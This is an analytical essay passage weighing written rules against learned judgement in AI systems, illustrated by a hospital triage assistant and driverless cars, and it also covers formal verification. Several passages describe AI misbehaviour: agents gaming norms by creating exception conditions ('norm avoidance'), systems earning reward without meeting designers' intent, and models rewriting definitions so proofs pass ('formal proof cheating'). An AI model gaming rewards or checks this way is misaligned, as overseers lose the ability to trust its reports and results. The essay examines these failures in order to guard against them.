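| Formal languages | Examples can convey a requirement that a given logic or reward misstates | Training by reward brings back the limits of rewards |
| Computation | Nobody has to prove that a formula holds before using the model | Guarantees for every input are still hard to get, and there may be no precise property to prove |
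| Learned concepts | No written rule depends on a predicate with the wrong meaning | The model can still respond to the wrong feature, and has no named predicates for people to inspect |
| Reasons and attitudes | Training on reasons can improve conduct in new situations | A good explanation doesn't prove that the model acted for that reason |

The benefit can depend on how the model learns. Suppose the town that wants to give each of two firms one contract trains a purchasing program with a separate reward for each decision. If the program can't see who got the last contract, it has the same problem as before. If the town instead trains a model on complete pairs of decisions that officials have marked as fair or unfair, the model can learn the pattern, though the town could also write this rule in one line and check it.

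No choice of training data would resolve the conflict between fairness measures in COMPAS. People would have to calculate a learned model's error rates for each group to find out which measures it favoured.

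## Choosing between hybrid and purely learned designs

No design avoids all of these limits, so engineers have to choose which ones to deal with. For example, a hospital buying software to help triage emergency patients could choose a hybrid design or a purely learned one. The two fail in different ways, and different people can find and fix the faults in each.

### What written rules are good for

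Suppose a regulator lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. In a hybrid design, a pharmacist changes one number in a table, and the software applies the new limit. The pharmacist can read the rule without knowing anything about the trained model. In a purely learned design, developers would have to retrain the model or add the new limit to its instructions, then test whether it followed the limit in a wide range of cases and whether the change had affected anything else.

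A rule can also provide a guarantee. If software checks every proposed dose against the table and blocks any that is too high, no dose above the limit gets through, whatever the model has learned. Tests give much weaker assurance. A model that makes a dangerous mistake once in every thousand cases has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 independent test cases without an error. If a hospital relied on that test and used the model for 100,000 patients a year, it could have about a hundred dangerous mistakes annually.

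### What learned judgement is good for

A model trained on enough consultations might respond to cues that hardly anyone would have written a rule about, such as a patient's glances. For example, a man in the emergency department may say he is fine while he is grey and sweating and glances at his partner before answering each question. An experienced nurse would probably want to talk to him alone.

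In many hybrid designs, the learned component has to pass its findings to the rule component as predicates. For this man it might output in_pain = false, because that is what he said, and the rule component would receive nothing about the glance. Even accurate predicates leave out whatever nobody thought to name. Reasoning shortcuts also arise at this interface between the two components. A purely learned design doesn't have the interface, so in principle every detail of the conversation can affect the final decision. The model may still ignore the glance, though, and then nobody can fix the problem by finding and adding a missing predicate.

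### The middle of the continuum

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, arrange designs along a continuum, from rules that people impose to values that a system infers entirely from data. They argue that most existing work lies near the two ends and that the middle, where people state the principles and the system learns how to act on them, is more promising. Rules express a principle directly and make a system easier for regulators to oversee, but they are hard to write for open-ended situations, can contradict one another and miss preferences that people can't put into words. Learning can pick up those preferences and apply them to new situations, but it takes a lot of experience and offers no guarantees, and a system may find ways to earn its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

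Their middle category includes Constitutional AI, so it is broader than "hybrid design" as used so far. A hospital that bought a model trained this way would get a document that staff can read, but no formula to check the model against.

Listing the faults of rules and of learned models is not enough to justify a hybrid, because a hybrid can have the faults of both. For example, a rule about distressed patients may be too rigid and also depend on a network that misreads distress.

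How engineers connect the parts determines whether their faults add up. Suppose a rule is right in 95% of cases and a network supplies its predicates correctly in 95%. The rule works only if the network does too, so if the errors are independent, both are right in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases, which is less reliable than either part. Now suppose a learned policy proposes something dangerous in 5% of cases and a shield catches 95% of those proposals. Because the shield is a backup, a dangerous action gets through only when both fail, in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. But a shield will also block some harmless actions, and it is a poor backup if it relies on the same faulty network as the policy.

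Combining rules with learning can also create a new fault, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent trained to earn rewards within a set of norms may learn to game them, for example by bringing about the conditions that suspend one. If a taxi is allowed to speed when carrying an injured passenger, a learning program might look for injured passengers whenever it is late. This could happen even if every norm and exception were reasonable, and the taxi would not technically break any rule.

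Another weakness of a shield is that someone can remove it. Tennant and colleagues describe an argument that ethical reasoning would be more robust if developers trained it together with a system's other abilities, because nobody could then remove it without damaging the rest. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a finished language model may only add a "safety wrapper" that is easy to undo. This is a reason to start moral training early, but developers who do so could still add a shield.

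Kim and colleagues have a different objection to the kind of hybrid that Wallach and Allen proposed. They accept that it has practical advantages for teaching a machine, but deny that it amounts to genuine ethical reasoning. They may be right, but a hospital mainly needs correct doses and someone accountable for them, and it can have both without a machine that reasons as a moral agent.

### Five questions about each requirement

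Engineers don't have to choose one design for everything a system does. They can take each requirement separately and ask:

- **Are its terms settled?** If informed people agree about nearly every case, a rule can state the requirement. If they don't, someone with the authority to do so has to make a ruling or decide case by case.
- **Can the system observe its predicates?** A number in a database is a much better basis for a rule than a network's estimate of someone's state of mind.
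- **Are its exceptions few?** Engineers can write down three exceptions and test them. If people keep thinking of new ones, a learned component or a person will probably do better.
- **How bad is one violation?** If a single violation can kill someone, a low average error rate isn't enough, and a guarantee may be worth some rigidity.
- **Who must be able to audit it?** A pharmacist can check a written limit in a minute. Auditing a network takes specialists and test data, and mostly shows how often it goes wrong.

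Engineers can write a rule for a requirement when its terms are settled, its predicates are observable and it has few exceptions. Severe violations and outside auditors are reasons to have a rule even if it is cruder than the requirement. If a violation could be fatal but the terms are unsettled, engineers can write a rule that forbids the clearly unacceptable cases and leave the rest to a person. Prakken's conclusion that no single approach was good enough for cars probably applies to most systems with several requirements.

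### A triage assistant with seven requirements

Consider an imaginary assistant in a hospital emergency department. It talks to patients as they arrive, reads their records and vital signs, and suggests how urgently each one needs a doctor. It can also propose tests and a first dose of a painkiller. The hospital might divide seven requirements like this:

| Requirement | Who or what handles it | Specification gap that remains |
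|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | A rule | The record may omit drugs taken at home, and a dose within the limit can still be wrong for the patient |
| Recorded consent | A rule, which calls a doctor in emergencies | A recorded "yes" may not be free or informed |
| Confidentiality | A rule for access to records, learned judgement for conversation, a doctor for exceptional disclosures | An innocent remark can reveal a diagnosis |
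| Non-discrimination | Rules for inputs and statistics, people to choose the measure of fairness | Good figures on the chosen measure don't ensure that each patient is treated fairly |
| Proportionate risk | A learned estimate of the risks, a doctor's decision | No formula gives the amount of risk that a benefit justifies |
| Respect | Learned judgement, with staff supervising | Polite words can come from a hospital that doesn't take its patients seriously |
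| An explanation the patient can use | A rule for the contents, learned judgement for the wording, a nurse to check understanding | A clear explanation may not give the real reason for the decision |

Dose limits are the easiest to place, since a rule does well on all five questions. For an adult taking paracetamol, the rule could be

□ (taken_24h + next_dose ≤ 4 g)

where taken_24h is the amount taken in the past 24 hours. A patient who took a cold remedy at breakfast may not know that it contained paracetamol, in which case the rule would add up the wrong numbers. The assistant can reduce this gap by asking about cold remedies, which is a job for the learned component.

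A consent rule can require a patient's recorded agreement before every blood test. The main exception, for patients who are unconscious or too confused to agree, is easy to state, but it may be hard to recognise when it applies. The software therefore stops and calls a doctor to decide. This takes some time, but the judgement is serious and the software can't make it.

Confidentiality rules are easy to write for who may open which record, but harder to write for what the assistant may say in conversation. For example, telling a caller that a patient is on the maternity ward may disclose a pregnancy. Engineers could forbid the assistant from naming wards, but then it couldn't direct visitors whom patients have invited. A doctor has to decide whether to disclose information to protect someone else.

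Software can calculate how often the assistant gives seriously ill patients from each group a low rating. A rule can keep ethnicity out of the urgency score, but patients who describe their pain through an interpreter may still get worse ratings. The hospital also has to choose between conflicting fairness measures, and it should do so publicly.

Deciding whether to scan a child who has fallen and hit her head is an example of proportionate risk. A scan could reveal bleeding but exposes her to radiation. A model may estimate both risks better than a tired doctor can, but the doctor and the parents still have to decide what chance of bleeding is small enough to ignore.

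Respect is the hardest requirement to formalize, judged by the questions about terms, predicates and exceptions. A few minimum rules are still useful, such as using the name a patient has given, but respect depends mostly on tone and timing. Staff can read samples of conversations and correct any problems. For explanations, a rule can require the assistant to tell patients their urgency category, the likely wait and which symptoms mean they should return to the desk. A nurse can then check whether a patient can use the explanation by asking what they would do if the pain got worse, though this doesn't show whether the explanation is true.

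### Deadlines, priorities and simulated taxis

Several designs from 2026 divide the work similarly. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose using formally verified law to train language models. A model translates a legal text into a program, and a small, separate checker examines the program. The model earns full credit if the program is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails a check on its content, and no credit otherwise.

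A hybrid design suits settled law, such as the German rules for calculating deadlines. Suppose a letter that arrives on Saturday 31 January 2026 starts a period of one month. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month, Saturday 28 February. Because that is a weekend, the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. A checker can verify such calculations for every possible date.

For unsettled terms, the checker examines only the structure of the argument. Under a legal test of proportionality, a measure must have a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and proportionate in the narrow sense. The checker can confirm that an argument addresses these four requirements in order. In the triage example, it could reject a recommendation for a scan if the argument didn't address a safer test, but it would accept the recommendation if the argument gave a bad reason for ruling that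 test out.

Heydari and Leowald expect the settled part of the law to grow as courts decide more cases. If a court has held that a moped counts as a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, a motor scooter that poses the same danger counts too. An ambulance raises a consideration that the court never weighed, so the precedent doesn't settle whether an ambulance counts. Precedents therefore help most when new cases resemble old ones.

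They also argue that a model can't game this reward, because a sound checker never rewards what it can't certify. That is true of what the checker certifies, but a program could pass every test and still misstate the law in a case the tests left out, which they acknowledge as the specification gap. The design is still a proposal, and they have not compared it with existing systems. They cite work by others in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into syntactically valid code 88.8% of the time, but such code can still contain the wrong rule.

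*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) argues that explicit ethical properties should be part of a model's development from the start. Each property is either violated or not, and has a priority. In the paper's example, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, a program finds the highest priority at which their violations differ and prefers the action with fewer violations there. If the actions have identical violations, the program reports that it can't decide.

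This handles some unlisted exceptions. If protecting life is a higher property than obeying traffic law, the car at a red light with an ambulance behind it should roll over the line, although nobody wrote an exception for ambulances. But the program has to receive the information that staying put endangers life, and Drechsler and Plump stress that their guarantees depend on such descriptions being correct.

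Drechsler and Plump also allow "hard" properties, which take precedence over all the others, and use non-discrimination as their example. This could cause serious harm in triage. Suppose the assistant recommends moving a woman with abdominal pain up the queue because she may have an ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening complication of early pregnancy. If engineers count any use of a patient's sex as discrimination, the program will leave her where she is, because a hard property takes precedence even over protecting life. They could define discrimination as the unjustified use of sex, but then someone has to judge what is justified. Drechsler and Plump have written a small demonstration program for comparing actions but have not yet used it to train a model.

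Alcaraz's pipeline has gone further experimentally. A reinforcement learning agent does the task, while software advisers representing different stakeholders exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in each situation. Writing all the reasons for and against each norm by hand would take too long, so a second part extracts them from data. A third part is meant to prevent norm avoidance. Alcaraz evaluated each part in experiments, testing the advisers in simulated taxi environments that are far simpler than a hospital or a city street. Alcaraz leaves more complex environments and formal guarantees to future work.

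### Careful and competent drivers

Both kinds of design are already on public roads. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has traditionally divided driving among separate modules for perceiving, predicting and planning, which gives engineers places to insert explicit checks. Wayve, a London company, is known for end-to-end learning, in which a trained network goes from sensor data to driving decisions. Waymo also relies heavily on trained networks, so the two approaches differ only in degree. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that both companies and the Chinese firm Baidu were testing taxis in London in October 2026. Wayve had begun carrying passengers the month before, with a safety driver in each car.

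The British government's consultation, *Automated vehicles*, reports that over 56.7 million miles in the United States up to January 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury. The consultation gives no such figures for an end-to-end system.

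These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than typical drivers where they operate, but weak evidence for explicit rules, because Waymo's sensors, maps and choice of streets could explain much of the difference. Deaths are also too rare to compare. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles even with human drivers. Accident records therefore don't yet show which kind of design is safer.

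The designs differ in how easily engineers can change them. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lights from 30 to 20 miles an hour. In a car with an explicit limit, engineers could update a map. A network that had learned its speed from older Welsh footage might keep driving at 30 until its developers retrained it or gave it the limit as an input. A network that learns from people can also copy their faults, such as following too closely. Under the draft British principles, any data from human drivers should represent people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

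Britain's legal standard applies to both designs. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a car that occasionally breaks a rule can still pass. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, research for the Department for Transport, notes that the safety benchmark is the careful and competent driver, the standard by which British law already judges people.

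The "competent and careful" standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Law Commissions, which advise the government on law reform, also considered requiring cars to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents agreed and 39% disagreed, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard.

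Nobody has produced a clear definition of the phrase. The government considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met it. It proposes ten principles about behaviour instead. British driving examiners are helping to adapt their own assessment framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark based on drivers who are good enough to enter the training programme for examiners. These approaches define careful driving partly by reference to people who can recognise it, which is sensible because the term is hard to define.

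When a person passes a driving test, examiners can assume many abilities they didn't test, such as knowing that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. They can't safely assume that a network has these abilities, so the government will also have to assess how the cars perform every year once they are in use.

The ten principles suit different components. One requires cars to drive themselves only within their design limits. If the limit is a map boundary, a rule can enforce it exactly. Another requires them to be considerate around pedestrians and cyclists, which is much closer to respect. A third covers safe interaction with emergency services, including responding to their instructions. The government left explainability out because it thinks other parts of the regulations can handle it better. A car whose decisions nobody can explain could therefore satisfy the principles,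 which removes one advantage a hybrid might have had at this stage.

### Choosing what to prove

Formal proof used to be one of the most laborious parts of a design with written rules. It historically took years of expert effort, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 the company reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

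OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read. Nobody has to read them, because although a model may write nonsense, a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper for this reason.

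People still have to read the statement that the model proved. In this case the statement was easy to choose, because developers had already written tests that feed the libraries unusual inputs to see whether they crash, and software converted these tests into formal specifications. "The program doesn't crash" has a settled meaning, a computer can observe whether it is true, and it has no exceptions to list. Hardly any ethical requirement comes with a specification this good.

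In the triage assistant, a model could now easily prove that the dose-checking code never allows a dose above the limit in the table, but the proof would still be valid if someone had typed the limit as 40 g instead of 4 g. A model could also prove that the software never orders a blood test without recorded consent, and that proof would hold even if nurses ticked the consent box out of habit.

A model that writes proofs may alter the definitions so that a proof succeeds. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) warn of this "formal proof cheating" in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*. For instance, a model asked to prove that no urgent patient waits too long might define "too long" as more than a day. The checker would accept the proof because the logic is correct, so someone who understands emergency medicine has to read the definitions.

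Models can also help write specifications. In a proof of concept covering two driving scenarios, Rehan and colleagues have a language model break a driving goal into conditions and translate them into logic, and a solver then checks for contradictions. In one example, the pipeline merges "driver maintains control of the vehicle" with "driver is aware of surrounding traffic" because it treats them as the same underlying condition. But a driver can hold a car steady without noticing a cyclist. Joining the two with "and" keeps both requirements, but engineers can no longer test or change one without the other. The solver can't detect this kind of mistake because the merged condition doesn't contradict anything.

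Cheap proofs still strengthen the case for hybrid designs. If a model can redo a proof overnight, a hospital can correct a limit or add an exception without paying for months of expert work, and immediately learn whether the change conflicts with another rule. But hospitals may be tempted to concentrate on what they can prove. A hospital could have a complete proof about the assistant's consent records while nobody reads the conversations in which patients agreed.
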